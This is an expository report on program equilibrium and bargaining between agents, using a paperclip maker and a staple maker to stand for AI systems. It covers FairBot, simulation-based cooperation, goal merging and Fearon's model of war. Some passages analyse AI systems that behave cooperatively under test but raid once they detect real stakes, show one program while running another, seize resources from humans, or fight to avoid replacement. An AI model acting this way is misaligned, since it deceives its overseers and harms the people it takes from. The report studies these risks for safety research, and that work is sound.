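Löb's theorem concerns formal systems, meaning sets of axioms and rules of proof, that are strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Suppose such a system can prove that if it can prove a statement P, then P is true. Then it can also prove P itself. The system can therefore prove its own reliability only about statements it can prove anyway, which is surprising because one might expect a reliable system to prove its reliability about every statement.

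Let A be the statement that the paperclip maker's FairBot cooperates, and B the statement that the staple maker's FairBot cooperates. The argument then runs as follows:

1. From the text of the programs, the system can prove that if B is provable then A is true, and that if A is provable then B is true.
2. So if A and B are both provable, both are true.
3. Any proof of "A and B" yields a proof of A and a proof of B.
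4. The system can therefore prove that if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true.
5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove "A and B".

Each FairBot therefore finds the proof it seeks, and both cooperate. The argument holds even if the two programs have different text or are written in different programming languages. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* extends the theorem to programs that examine only proofs up to a certain length. Two such programs still cooperate, even with different limits, as long as both limits are high enough.

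Oesterheld describes a variant that doesn't require Löb's theorem. This program cooperates if it can prove that, if it cooperates, the other program will too. When it meets a copy of itself, the proof is easy because both halves of this conditional are the same statement.

FairBot's one flaw, for the paperclip maker, is that it cooperates with programs that would cooperate even if it defected. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove, in a slightly stronger system, that the other program would defect against one that always defects. So PrudentBot defects against unconditional cooperators, as Danielson's reciprocal cooperators do. The table gives the paperclip maker's payoff for three programs it might submit.

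| Paperclip maker's program | Staple maker always raids | Staple maker always cooperates | Staple maker uses FairBot | Staple maker uses PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always raids | 1 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| PrudentBot | 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

Against these four opponents, PrudentBot never does worse than a program that always raids, and it does better against two of them. This improves on Gauthier's position, because the paperclip maker can submit PrudentBot without assurance that enough others are constrained. It could still do worse than by always raiding if it faced a program that cooperated only with unconditional raiders. Barasz and colleagues found no satisfactory sense in which any program of this kind is the best.

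### Simulating the other

Proofs are practical only if the programs are simple enough to reason about. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that it may be impossible to prove anything useful about what a large neural network will do. But one can still run it. The obvious program would run the other agent's program and copy its action. If both agents used this program, neither would finish, because each run would start another.

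Oesterheld (2018) found a simple remedy in *Robust program equilibrium*. With a small probability, his program cooperates without looking at the other program. Otherwise it simulates the other program's response to it and copies that response. If the probability is 5%, two of these programs simulate each other in a chain that ends after 19 simulations on average. The last program cooperates, the one that simulated it copies this, and so on back to the start, so the two programs always cooperate with each other. A program that always raids gets 1.2 on average against Oesterheld's program, only slightly more than the 1 it would get from mutual raiding.

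The small probability of skipping the simulation can't be too large. Suppose the staple maker's program raids in one case out of a hundred. Each raid on a cooperating partner gains the staple maker 2. But the paperclip maker's program will usually simulate the staple maker's program, and one simulation in a hundred will show a raid. The paperclip maker's program will then raid in response, and the staple maker will lose 3. Occasional raids therefore bring no net gain as long as the paperclip maker's program simulates at least two thirds of the time. Tit for tat also required a weight of two thirds on the future, and Oesterheld argues that his program is similar to tit for tat, except that the earlier rounds take place only in simulation.

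With three or more players, the same trick can run forever. If each program usually simulates two others, the number of simulations grows without limit. Cooper and colleagues fix this by giving all the programs the same random numbers, which determine how many imaginary rounds have already taken place. Each simulated program receives a shortened list of these numbers, so it acts as if it were in an earlier round. Such programs can reach the range of results that the folk theorem allows in repeated games, but simulation can't reach all of those results without the shared random numbers.

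Programmers who prefer proofs can also deal with programmers who prefer simulation. According to *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022), the two kinds of program cooperate with each other, and neither side can gain by switching to something else. Two other approaches ask for less than a proof or an exact simulation. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) starts from the idea of cooperating with opponents that are similar to oneself, and *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses language models as approximate readers of each other's programs. (Language models have also played these games themselves, as in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025).)

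### What readable programs leave open

None of these programs refers to paperclips or staples. The makers' goals matter only when the makers choose which program to submit, and for that each maker only needs to rank the outcomes by its own goal. The results therefore hold for any pair of goals that produces a prisoner's dilemma.

The programs don't refer to payoffs either, so the argument from Löb's theorem works just as well if "cooperate" and "defect" are exchanged throughout FairBot. The resulting program cooperates *unless* it can prove that the other program will defect. When two of these programs meet, each proves that the other will defect, so both defect, even though their rule looks more generous than FairBot's.

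In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) solved the open problem of what happens when the generous-looking program meets FairBot. They give both programs the same limit on proof length. Swapping the words for the two moves turns each program into the other, and any proof about them remains a proof of the same length. The two programs must therefore make opposite moves. If FairBot cooperated, the other program would have to raid, but FairBot never cooperates with a raider. So FairBot raids, and the generous-looking program loses all its wire. A computer has checked every step of the proof.

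Mutual raiding remains an equilibrium alongside cooperation. If the staple maker submits a program that always raids, the paperclip maker can't get more than 1, whatever program it submits. Duclaux and colleagues prove that mutual raiding remains an equilibrium no matter how much the programs can see of each other.

Unequal results are possible too. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria allow much the same range of outcomes as the folk theorem, but in a single meeting and even for agents that don't care about the future. In Oesterheld's example, one player always cooperates and the other cooperates 60% of the time. With the makers' payoffs, if the paperclip maker raids 40% of the time, it gets 3.8 on average and the staple maker gets 1.8. The staple maker accepts this because if it submits any other program, the paperclip maker's program will certainly raid, leaving the staple maker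 with 1. At the extreme, the paperclip maker could raid two thirds of the time, leaving the staple maker no better off than if both always raided.

### Adopting a goal in order to be trusted

Unlike a program written for one game, a final goal guides an agent in situations that nobody foresaw. An agent might therefore do better to adopt the final goal of honoring its commitments, which Bostrom classes as social signaling. He adds that agents able to change their goals flexibly and transparently could use this ability to enforce deals among themselves.

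The change to the paperclip maker's goals has to be large enough to outweigh what it could gain by breaking its promise. Suppose it comes to regard a broken promise as being as bad as losing some number of tons of wire. Raiding a cooperating neighbor gains it 2 tons, so any number above 2 will protect the staple maker's present store. But if the number is 10 and the staple maker later has 12 tons to steal, the paperclip maker will break its promise. The staple maker therefore needs to know how heavily its neighbor weighs a promise and how great the temptation could become. The paperclip maker, in turn, should promise to leave the wire alone only as long as the staple maker does the same, because an unconditional promise could leave it with nothing.

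Bostrom also mentions that an agent can have a reason to change its goals if others have preferences about them. The staple maker, for example, would prefer a neighbor that cared about staples.

### Merging two goals

In *trade or merge?*, Wei Dai (2008) took this idea further by comparing two AIs to two companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to bargain, enforce contracts and cope with what each doesn't know about the other. Merging avoids some of these problems, but the companies then have to make sure that the people running the merged company serve its interests. Two AIs could avoid the need for such oversight by building a third AI to pursue a weighted average of their goals and giving it everything they own. Alternatively, each could keep what it owns and change its goal to the same weighted average.

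Suppose the makers keep their stores and give equal weight to paperclips and staples. They now have the same goal, so each cell of the table needs only one number, the average of the two old payoffs.

| | Staple maker cooperates | Staple maker raids |
|---|---|---|
| **Paperclip maker cooperates** | 3 | 2.5 |
| **Paperclip maker raids** | 2.5 | 1 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other maker does, because the raid wastes a ton and neither maker cares who gets the rest. The change also serves the old goals. The original paperclip maker wanted wire for paperclips, and three tons now go into paperclips instead of the one ton that mutual raiding would have left. It therefore had an instrumental reason to start caring about staples, even though it didn't value them for their own sake.

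The weights can't be too far from equal. Let *m* be the weight on paperclips and 1 − *m* the weight on staples. If only the paperclip maker raids, the result is worth 5*m*, compared with 3 if both cooperate. When *m* is above 0.6, the shared goal is therefore better served if the paperclip maker takes all the wire, and the staple maker, which now has the same goal, would let it. When *m* is below 0.4, the staple maker takes it all instead. An agent that foresaw losing everything this way would have refused to change its goal.

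The weights matter even more if the makers build a single successor, because it can divide all six tons as it likes without wasting any. If *m* is only 0.55, turning everything into paperclips is worth 3.3 and an equal division is worth 3, so the successor makes no staples, and the staple maker would have done better by fighting. If each factory could process only four tons, the successor would use four for paperclips and two for staples, which is better for both makers than the one ton each that they would get by raiding. Without such a limit, the makers would have to build a minimum number of staples into the new goal. In practice, the weights would depend largely on the two sides' bargaining power.

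Dai suggested that whole societies of AIs might merge into a single agent, a singleton in Bostrom's sense. He thought that AIs that instead changed their own goals might not get that far, because they might need a trusted third party to check the change, and there would be no third party once only two groups remained.

A merger protects only those who take part in it. If the two makers combined, they would have no new reason to spare a third neighbor that made nails, and might find that neighbor easier to rob. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* draws a similar conclusion about people, because AIs that could merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves. That weakens the economist Robin Hanson's hope that robots would respect human property if they used the same laws for that purpose. The essay adds that an AI that humans can shut down might be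 unable to merge with one they can't.

### Whether the program shown is the program running

In Tennenholtz's game, a computer runs the same programs that the players have read. Outside the game, the paperclip maker could show the staple maker a FairBot and run something else. Even if the staple maker could inspect the machine and see FairBot running, it would still need to know that FairBot controlled the trucks. Tennenholtz notes that a computer may run the players' programs without having the authority to carry out the moves they select.

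Duclaux and colleagues show that if both makers could replace any program they submitted with one that made a different move but looked identical to the neighbor, the only equilibrium outcomes would be those of the original game. Neither maker's program could respond to the other's replacement, so both makers would raid. This would be true even if each could learn a great deal about the other's program, because neither could tell which move the other's program would make.

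Testing has the same weakness. The staple maker could run its neighbor's program through a thousand imaginary encounters, but if the program can distinguish these from a real encounter, it can cooperate in every test and still raid when real wire is at stake. Simulation by another program would fail in the same way. Oesterheld's program avoids this only on the assumption that the program it simulates can't tell that it is in a simulation.

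Dai thought merging would be easier to verify, because proving which program an existing AI is running seemed to him much harder than checking a new one while both sides build it. The two makers could build their successor in a place both could watch. But they would still have to understand what they were building, and each would need to be sure the other had handed over all its wire.

### Private information

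Two makers could be certain of each other's programs and still disagree about the situation they are in. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* gives the example of a threat that one side thinks is credible and the other thinks is a bluff. Suppose the staple maker says it has hidden traps in its store. How likely the paperclip maker thinks this is depends partly on what it believed beforehand. In AI systems that learn from data, these starting beliefs might come from accidents of training, such as the random numbers training began with or the other agents a system met. Both makers could reason well from different starting beliefs and end up in a fight that neither wanted.

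Private information also makes it harder to merge goals. If the weight given to each goal depends on what its maker would get without a merger, each maker has a reason to exaggerate its strength.

### Racing to commit first

Because so many unequal arrangements can be equilibria, each maker has a reason to bind itself before the other does. Suppose the paperclip maker irrevocably submits a program that raids 40% of the time if the staple maker's program always cooperates, and raids every time otherwise. If the staple maker reads this program before binding itself, its best option is to cooperate and accept 1.8. The paperclip maker then gets 3.8, more than it would have got from equal terms.

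The staple maker can make the same demand. If both do so before either has seen the other's program, neither demand is met and both end up raiding. In the table, a maker that makes no demand is assumed to accept whatever terms the other sets.

| | Staple maker is flexible | Staple maker demands more |
|---|---|---|
| **Paperclip maker is flexible** | 3, 3 | 1.8, 3.8 |
| **Paperclip maker demands more** | 3.8, 1.8 | 1, 1 |

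With these numbers, the paperclip maker does better by making the demand if it thinks the staple maker is less than 50% likely to make one. The ability to bind oneself, which made cooperation possible, can therefore also lead two capable agents into a fight. An agent rushing to commit first may also have to do so before it has learned much about the other.

An agent can discourage such demands by binding itself to refuse unfair terms, even if it refuses only some of the time. If the staple maker accepted the 1.8 seven times out of ten and raided the other three, the paperclip maker would average 2.96 from its demand, slightly less than the 3 it would get from equal terms. But this works only if both makers agree on what is fair, and the example of Gauthier's rule and Nash's rule showed that reasonable agents may not. The Center on Long-Term Risk cites experiments in which one person offered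 another a share of a sum of money, and both got nothing if the other person rejected the offer. Average offers were usually between 42% and 48% of the money among Western students, but ranged from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies. AI systems from separate developers might differ at least as much.

The makers could try to agree on a standard of fairness before making demands. But every standard favors one of them over another, so they would have to bargain over the standard too, with the same risk of failure. The Center therefore thinks the developers of such systems may be better placed to solve this problem than the systems themselves. Developers know less about which standard would benefit them, so they have less to argue about. They could make their systems compatible or build a single one together, although they too might insist on different terms.

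## Compare agreement with taking when one side is much stronger

The arguments so far have mostly assumed two makers that can do each other equal harm. David Hume considered a case where one side can do no harm. In *Of Justice*, he argued that rules about property and promises exist only because they are useful, and he looked for conditions that would make them useless. If nature gave everyone more than they could want, for example, nobody would bother with property. He then imagined a rational species living among us, so much weaker in body and mind that it could never resist us or make us suffer for provoking it. He wrote that the laws of humanity would bind us to treat these creatures gently, but we would not "lie under any restraint of justice with regard to them." They would have to give up whatever we wanted, so they could own nothing, and only our kindness would restrain us.

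*Hume on Resentment* points out that the creatures could still obey orders, hand over possessions and resent their position. But they would have no part in the conventions that create rights. Zagorac, in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, calls the passage controversial, and Hume's own examples help explain why. He thought it plainly described how humans stand towards animals, but in his human examples the superiority was either imaginary or incomplete. He wrote that Europeans had been tempted to imagine themselves as far above Indigenous peoples as above animals, and had thrown off both justice and humanity in dealing with them. He added that men in many nations had reduced women to something like slavery, though women could usually break up the men's alliance by charm and persuasion.

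Hume's conclusion is harsher when the stronger party is a paperclip maker, which has no kindness to restrain it. If the staple maker can neither resist nor retaliate, nothing in Hume's account protects its wire. But most weaker parties can do some damage or offer something in return, and how much they can do affects the terms they get.

### Whether a deal exists and how good it is

Two sides may both prefer some deal to fighting even if it gives the weaker side almost nothing. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why rational states ever fight, since war destroys things they could have divided. Suppose the two makers dispute 100 tons of wire. The paperclip maker would win a fight with probability *p*, and the winner would take everything. Whoever won, the paperclip maker would lose *a* tons by fighting and the staple maker would lose *b* tons. On average, the paperclip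 maker would get 100*p* − *a* from a fight, and the staple maker would get 100(1 − *p*) − *b*.

The paperclip maker therefore prefers any share above 100*p* − *a* to a fight. The staple maker prefers any deal that leaves the paperclip maker with less than 100*p* + *b*. Fearon calls the shares between these limits the bargaining range. Its width is *a* + *b*, the two sides' combined losses from fighting, so some deal is better for both whenever fighting causes any loss.

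We can use Nash's solution from *The Bargaining Problem* to pick one deal from the range. The disagreement point is what each party gets without a deal, which here is what each expects from a fight. When the parties can divide the wire freely and value every ton equally, Nash's solution gives each party that amount plus half of the total they save by not fighting.

| Paperclip maker's chance of winning | Its cost of conflict | Staple maker's cost of conflict | Staple maker's possible shares | Its share under Nash's solution |
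|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 40 to 60 | 50 |
| 99% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 1 |
| 99% | 20 | 0.5 | 0.5 to 21 | 10.75 |

In the second row, both makers have reason to accept a deal, but the staple maker gets about one ton in a hundred. Nash's solution doesn't correct the imbalance of force, because the disagreement point already reflects it. In the third row, the staple maker is no more likely to win but can inflict heavy losses on the paperclip maker, and its share rises more than tenfold. Hume's creatures lack this ability. If the paperclip maker could always win without losses, it would concede nothing.

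Fearon's result requires that neither side prefers a gamble to a certain share of the same average size. This seems reasonable for most states, since a leader who kept gambling everything would eventually lose the country. The assumption is less safe for agents with arbitrary goals. Suppose each maker wants only to fill an order that takes 80 tons of wire. No division of 100 tons can satisfy both, but a fight between equals might give each a 40% chance of filling its order, with a 20% chance that the fight leaves too little wire for either.

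The makers could instead draw lots for the whole stock, which would raise each one's chance of filling its order to 50%. Fearon mentions Mafia bosses who avoided wars by drawing lots for construction contracts. He thinks lotteries and side payments usually offer a way out of disputes over something indivisible, but accepts that such a dispute could in principle make war rational. Powell (2006) disputes even that, arguing that the bargaining range is not empty. However, the maker that loses the draw has no chance of filling its order if it accepts the result, and still has a 40% chance if it fights. The lottery therefore helps only agents that will abide by the result after losing, which gives these makers an instrumental reason to be bound by it.

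### When taking beats trade

The bargaining range depends on the assumption that the weaker side can hand over part of what the stronger side wants. Suppose instead that the paperclip maker wants the 10 tons of steel in the staple maker's workshop, and that the staple maker would have to close if it gave up any of it. The paperclip maker would lose 3 tons in seizing the steel, for a net gain of 7 tons. It could instead leave the workshop standing and trade.

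Suppose trade brings the paperclip maker 2 tons of steel a round, and it values each round 0.8 times as much as the one before. Trade is then worth 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 tons, so it trades. If the staple maker can offer only 0.5 tons a round, trade is worth 2.5 tons, so the paperclip maker takes the steel. Trading and taking are equally good at 1.4 tons a round. If the staple maker can't offer that much, no deal is possible, however much it stands to lose, because it has nothing else to offer.

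The staple maker could improve its position by making the steel harder to take. If taking it used up 8 tons instead of 3, taking would be worth only 2, and even the poorer trade would be better. A more patient neighbor would also help. With a weight of 0.95, trade at 0.5 tons a round is worth 10, which is again more than taking is worth.

But patience helps the staple maker only if the paperclip maker gains the stolen steel just once. If a seizure yields steel every round, a more patient paperclip maker has more reason to take, as it did when a raid could eliminate the staple maker for good. For example, if the paperclip maker could keep the workshop running and get 1 ton a round from it, compared with 0.5 from trade, it would prefer trade at a weight of 0.8 but a seizure at 0.9.

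Some writers hope that comparative advantage will protect the weak. Under this principle, two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in a day the paperclip maker can dig 10 tons of ore or smelt 20, while the staple maker can dig 2 or smelt 1. A day of digging by the staple maker saves the paperclip maker a fifth of a day, enough to smelt 4 more tons. The paperclip maker gains as long as what it gives in return is worth less than the time saved.

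So trading with the staple maker is better than ignoring it, but may still be worse than replacing it. If the paperclip maker could clear the site and install a machine that dug 10 tons a day, it would compare those 10 tons, minus the resources needed for the machine and the clearance, with the 2 tons it now buys. Comparative advantage concerns how two parties should divide their work, assuming both remain.

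### A formal model of taking

Benson-Tilsen and Soares modeled this comparison mathematically in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (2016). Their universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step, an agent divides its resources among the regions and acts in each one. Its resources determine which actions are available, and its actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent assigns a value to each region's final state and follows the plan with the highest total.

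The agent is indifferent to a region if it values all of that region's possible states equally. A "cheap lunch" is a course of action in one region that may need resources to get started but never uses them up, and that brings in new resources at some point. Benson-Tilsen and Soares use solar panels as an illustration, since they cost energy to make and later repay it. They prove three results:

- If a cheap lunch can run on resources that some best plan leaves spare, then at least one best plan draws new resources from a region to which the agent is indifferent.
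- If those resources would allow a better result elsewhere than the agent could achieve without them, every best plan draws new resources from that region.
- This remains true when the agent cares somewhat about the region, provided that the improvement elsewhere is greater than the most that the region's state could matter to it.

For example, suppose the paperclip maker can achieve 30 units of value outside the staple maker's yard without using anything from the yard, and 37 units there if it uses resources from the yard. If changes to the yard itself can affect the value it achieves by less than 7 units, every best plan uses resources from the yard.

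A toy example, the Bit Universe, shows how thorough this can be. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or burnt. The agent can permanently burn a bit to gain one unit of energy, or spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. It wants as many 1s as possible and cares about some regions more than others. Suppose humans live in a region it doesn't care about. If the other regions contain at least as many 0s as the humans' region has bits, the agent burns every bit in the humans' region, or all but one. If it does care about that region, it still leaves at most one 0 there, and every other bit ends up as a 1 or burnt. In either case, inhabitants who valued the original pattern would lose it.

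Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer several optimists. Frank Tipler asserted that resources are so abundant that powerful agents would leave humanity alone. They reply that an agent that finds more energy in space can still take the energy on Earth, unless collecting it would use more resources than it yields. They estimate that each square meter of land receives around ten million joules of sunlight a day and holds about ten times as much chemical energy in living matter. Mark Waser argued that intelligent systems must become ethical because cooperation and trade are convergent means. They accept his reasoning where trade is the easiest way to get what humans have, which they think is a reasonable assumption as long as the machine is not much more powerful than the whole human race. But an agent that could get far more by rearranging the place where humans live would do so.

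The theorems are weaker than this conclusion, because an agent can draw resources from a region without seizing them. Wire that the paperclip maker bought from the staple maker would also count as a new resource. The best plan uses trade or force depending on which brings in more, and the theorems don't establish which does.

The model also can't show whether the paperclip maker would gain by binding itself. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that it handles other agents only by assuming that the main agent can predict the results of its actions wherever those agents are. No other agent in the model bargains with the main agent, or inspects it and treats it accordingly. In Gauthier's argument, any reason for constraint came from these responses, and they can matter even when the responding agent is weak.

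### Why a strong agent might bind itself

In the workshop with ten tons of steel and trade worth only 0.5 tons a round, the paperclip maker does best to seize the steel, which is worth 7 tons to it. Suppose the staple maker could expand to twenty tons of steel and then offer trade worth 2 tons a round. It won't expand if it expects to lose everything. A promise not to seize the steel wouldn't reassure it, because after the expansion a seizure would be worth 20 − 3 = 17 tons to the paperclip maker, while trade would be worth only 10.

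If the paperclip maker can bind itself never to seize the workshop, and the staple maker can verify this, the staple maker expands and the paperclip maker gets trade worth 10 tons. Without the constraint, the paperclip maker's best option is to take the steel now and get 7 tons. So it has an instrumental reason to accept a cooperative constraint, even though breaking it later would gain 7 tons. The staple maker doesn't need to threaten anyone to create this reason, because it produces more when it knows its workshop is safe.

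The paperclip maker would lose this reason to cooperate if the expanded workshop offered only 1.2 tons a round, because trade would then be worth 6 and taking the steel at once would still be better. Taking the steel would also be better if the paperclip maker could force the staple maker to expand, or could build and run an equally good workshop itself. A strong agent has reason to bind itself towards a weaker one when it needs something that the weaker one will produce only if it trusts the strong agent. A strong agent that can do more for itself needs fewer such things.

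### Gains made by force

Even an agent that intends to cooperate could improve its terms by using force before the bargaining starts. Suppose the paperclip maker gathers 6 tons a month working alone, the staple maker gathers 2, and together they could gather 12. If they start from 6 and 2 and divide the extra 4 tons equally, they end up with 8 and 4. But suppose the paperclip maker first raids its neighbor every month, taking 1.5 tons and using up 0.5 tons of its own to do it. It now has 7 tons and the staple maker has 0.5. If they divide the gains from cooperation equally from that starting point, the paperclip maker gets 9.25 tons and the staple maker gets 2.75.

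Gauthier wanted to keep such gains out of the bargain. His Lockean proviso forbids an agent to better its own position by worsening someone else's, unless it must do so to avoid becoming worse off itself. He judged "better" and "worse" against how each would have fared without the other. Under the proviso, the makers must bargain from 6 and 2, and the paperclip maker gets 1.25 tons less than it could have got by raiding first.

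He argues that terms based on coercion don't last. In his story, masters free their slaves in return for continued service, hoping to save the cost of guards and whips, but once free, the slaves have no reason to go on serving. This is a good argument against giving up the power to coerce. A paperclip maker that stops raiding but could start again tomorrow doesn't have this problem, because the staple maker still gets more by complying than by refusing.

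Gauthier also argued that rational agents would want to rule out threats, because threats waste effort and harm both sides. Two equals might well agree to this, because neither knows who would lose more. But the paperclip maker knows that the other side would. Its raids waste half a ton a month, but they increase its final share by more than a ton.

The staple maker could bind itself to refuse any terms based on the raids. That would deprive the paperclip maker of 2.25 tons a month, the difference between 9.25 and 7, and might persuade it to accept the proviso. But the paperclip maker could also bind itself to refuse anything less than 9.25. Each would lose the same amount from a deadlock, and the staple maker would have only half a ton a month during it, so nothing here shows that the paperclip maker should give way.

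The proviso compares each agent's position with how it would have fared alone, so it also seems to permit raids it was meant to forbid. If the paperclip maker would have gathered all 8 tons alone in the district, it can claim that taking the staple maker's 2 tons only keeps it from being worse off. Gauthier also applied the proviso only between agents that mean to cooperate, so it doesn't protect an agent whose cooperation nobody wants.

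A strong agent could have an instrumental reason to observe the proviso if other strong agents refused to deal with anyone who broke it. That reason would depend on the other agents' policy, so if they preferred to trade with successful raiders, the strong agent would have the same kind of reason to raid.

### Agents with nothing to offer

Gauthier accepted that a morality based on mutual benefit leaves out those who can't contribute, including animals, the unborn and people with some severe disabilities. Many philosophers regard this as a decisive objection to such theories. It doesn't refute a claim about what agents have reason to do, because that claim could be true even if its implications are unwelcome. But it does limit how much protection the weak can expect if the claim is true.

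The philosopher Peter Vanderschraaf replies that the critics needlessly assume that only those who contribute to the benefits of justice may share in them. He argues that a society can follow rules for mutual advantage and still extend the benefits to members who give nothing back. Suppose the two makers have a neighbor that makes nails. It gathers one ton of wire a night and cannot resist or trade. The makers leave each other and the nail maker alone, and if either maker raids anyone, all cooperation ends.

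If the paperclip maker breaks this rule, its best option is to raid both neighbors on the same night, for 5 + 1 = 6 tons. On every later night it gets 1.5 tons: 1 from fighting the staple maker and half of the nail maker's ton. Keeping the rule brings it 3 tons a night, which is at least as good overall if it values a ton on the next night at least two thirds as much as a ton tonight. A patient paperclip maker therefore has an instrumental reason to respect an agent that can do nothing for it, as long as the staple maker will punish any breach.

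This answers the charge that self-interest *must* exclude the powerless. But the two stronger makers could instead follow a rule under which they spare each other and split the nail maker's ton. Each would then get 3.5 tons a night, and the rule requires a weight of only one half. Both prefer it, and the nail maker has no say. Self-interest can sustain a protective rule that is already in force, but it gives these two makers no reason to adopt one. They might have a reason if either feared becoming as weak as the nail maker.

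The weak can also survive because a stronger party cares about them. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss this possibility in reply to Dung, who suggested that AI systems sharing human values might restrain those that don't. In their simple model, the larger the proportion of such systems, the more their side gets in a bargain. If 30% of powerful systems shared human values, they would get about 30% of the resources. If a single system ruled and had a 30% chance of sharing human values, humans would face a 70% chance of losing everything. Anyone who dislikes risk should prefer the certain 30% from bargaining.

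Cappelen and his co-authors then list reasons to doubt the model. The systems might fight instead of bargaining, the hostile ones might be able to destroy humanity easily despite the others, and the friendly ones might be less capable. The last point matters most here because humans in this model have no bargaining power and depend entirely on what their protectors can win for them.

### Whether strong agents would rather settle

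The best argument for expecting restraint from powerful agents is that conflict wastes resources they could use. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible has reason to avoid all unnecessary losses, including those from a war it would win. A more capable agent may also find it easier to get resources elsewhere, design deals that suit both sides, or avoid the other side.

Relations between species offer some encouragement, because the stronger side sometimes gains more from leaving the weaker alone than from attacking it. People could exterminate bees to avoid being stung, but they have good reason to protect them because bees pollinate crops. In Ethiopia, gelada monkeys let wolves wander among their young. The wolves mostly ignore this easy prey, apparently because they catch more rodents near the monkeys.

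But humans have also destroyed many species by clearing forests, usually without hostility towards what lived there. Greater capability makes it easier both to avoid a conflict and to win one, so we can't predict from capability alone which an agent will choose. The argument from waste also weakens as one side becomes stronger. Fighting over 100 tons would have wasted 20 when the makers were equal, but only one when the paperclip maker could win 99 times in 100, so the stronger maker had little to save by settling.

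Rory Svarc argues that AI systems could have goals that conflict with humanity's without destroying humanity. He points to states, which often have conflicting goals and seek power but don't usually destroy each other, partly because they may care a little about one another's people. He concludes that instrumental convergence is not enough to show that destructive conflict is likely. Cappelen and colleagues sympathize with his general point and agree that the strength of convergence arguments is unsettled. But they reply that peace between states relies on deterrence, which requires roughly comparable power, and a vastly more powerful AI might have nothing to fear from humans. They add that over thousands of years, even states run a serious risk of destroying everyone.

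Cappelen and his co-authors add that the way humans treat AI systems could strengthen the case for conflict. An agent that expects its makers to replace it, take what it produces and frustrate most of its goals has less to lose by fighting. In this report's language, such treatment lowers the agent's disagreement point and makes any agreement with humans less valuable to it unless the terms improve. Cappelen and his co-authors disagree with Svarc less than it might seem, because their argument requires only that convergence raise the probability of disaster by a few percentage points. Still, Svarc's comparison with states is weakest in the case that worries people most, where one side is too strong for the other to deter.

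### Why bargaining can still fail

Two parties may fail to reach a deal even when one exists that would leave both better off. In Fearon's example, two states are dividing $100, and each can fight for it at a cost of $20. If both are certain that they would win, each expects $80 from fighting, and no division gives both that much. Two rational parties with the same information should agree about the odds, so he attributes such disagreements to private information, like hidden weapons or secret plans.

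The two makers can disagree somewhat about the odds and still have a bargaining range. If each would lose 10 tons by fighting, their estimates can differ by 20 percentage points before the range disappears. If each would lose only half a ton, a difference of more than one point eliminates it. Suppose the paperclip maker thinks it will win 99 times in 100, so it will concede at most 1.5 tons. If the staple maker puts its own chances at 3% instead of 1%, it will refuse anything below 2.5 tons, and they fight. The stronger party loses little in a very one-sided conflict, so a small misunderstanding about the odds can start one.

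Fearon argues that the parties could avoid such misunderstandings by talking if they had no reason to lie. Suppose the staple maker may have hidden defenses that would let it win 30% of the time instead of 1%, and each side still loses half a ton by fighting. With the defenses, it would refuse any share below 29.5 tons. Without them, it would accept 0.5. The paperclip maker can make one offer. If it offers 29.5, it avoids a fight and keeps 70.5. If it offers 0.5, it keeps 99.5 when there are no defenses. When there are defenses, the staple maker refuses, and the paperclip maker gets 69.5 on average from the fight. The low offer is better unless the paperclip maker is at least 97% sure the defenses exist.

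An undefended staple maker would also claim to have defenses, since a convincing claim would raise its share from 0.5 to 29.5, so the claim alone is not evidence of defenses. Showing the defenses would prove they exist, but might also show the paperclip maker how to defeat them. If each side lost 10 tons in a fight, the paperclip maker would make the generous offer once it thought the defenses more likely than not. A strong agent is therefore more willing to gamble on its neighbor's weakness when it would lose less in winning.

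Unequal makers, like equal ones, can commit themselves to incompatible demands. In the one-sided dispute, demands of 99.3 tons and 1.2 tons both fall within the bargaining range, but together they exceed the 100 tons available. The Center on Long-Term Risk compares such failures with the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, when the American and Soviet governments came close to nuclear war even though both regarded it as a catastrophe. It considers the objection that two sides could fight a limited war and then resume bargaining. This may be impossible if the weapons are destructive enough or the commitments irrevocable. A much weaker side might not survive even a limited war.

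The weaker side can sometimes improve its position with a commitment of its own. Suppose the staple maker rigs its original workshop so that any raid will ruin the steel. The paperclip maker would then lose 3 tons by raiding the workshop and gain nothing, so it would do better to trade, even at 0.5 tons a round. But this could start another race to commit first, because the paperclip maker could bind itself to attack any rigged workshop. If both made these commitments, the paperclip maker would lose 3 tons and the staple maker would lose its workshop.

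## Check whether agreements survive a shift in power

The examples so far have mostly kept each maker's strength fixed. Suppose instead that the staple maker is stronger this year, but the paperclip maker is building machines that will make it stronger next year. Each year, they have to divide a delivery of 100 tons of wire. The staple maker would win a fight this year with probability 0.8, but the paperclip maker would win one next year with probability 0.9. Each maker would lose 20 tons of wire in a fight. The result would be permanent, so the winner of a fight this year would take both deliveries.

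### A war that wastes forty tons

If the staple maker attacks now, it can expect 0.8 × 200 − 20 = 140 tons. If it waits, it can get at most this year's entire delivery of 100 tons. Next year the paperclip maker could expect 0.9 × 100 − 20 = 70 tons from a fight and won't settle for less, so the staple maker will get at most 30. Peace is worth at most 130 tons, so the staple maker attacks.

Both makers know these numbers, and they can divide the wire however they like. Together they would get 200 tons from peace but only 160 from war. They still fight because the paperclip maker cannot guarantee this year what it will accept next year. Fearon called this a commitment problem. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* treats commitment problems and private information as the two most plausible reasons for rational agents to go to war.

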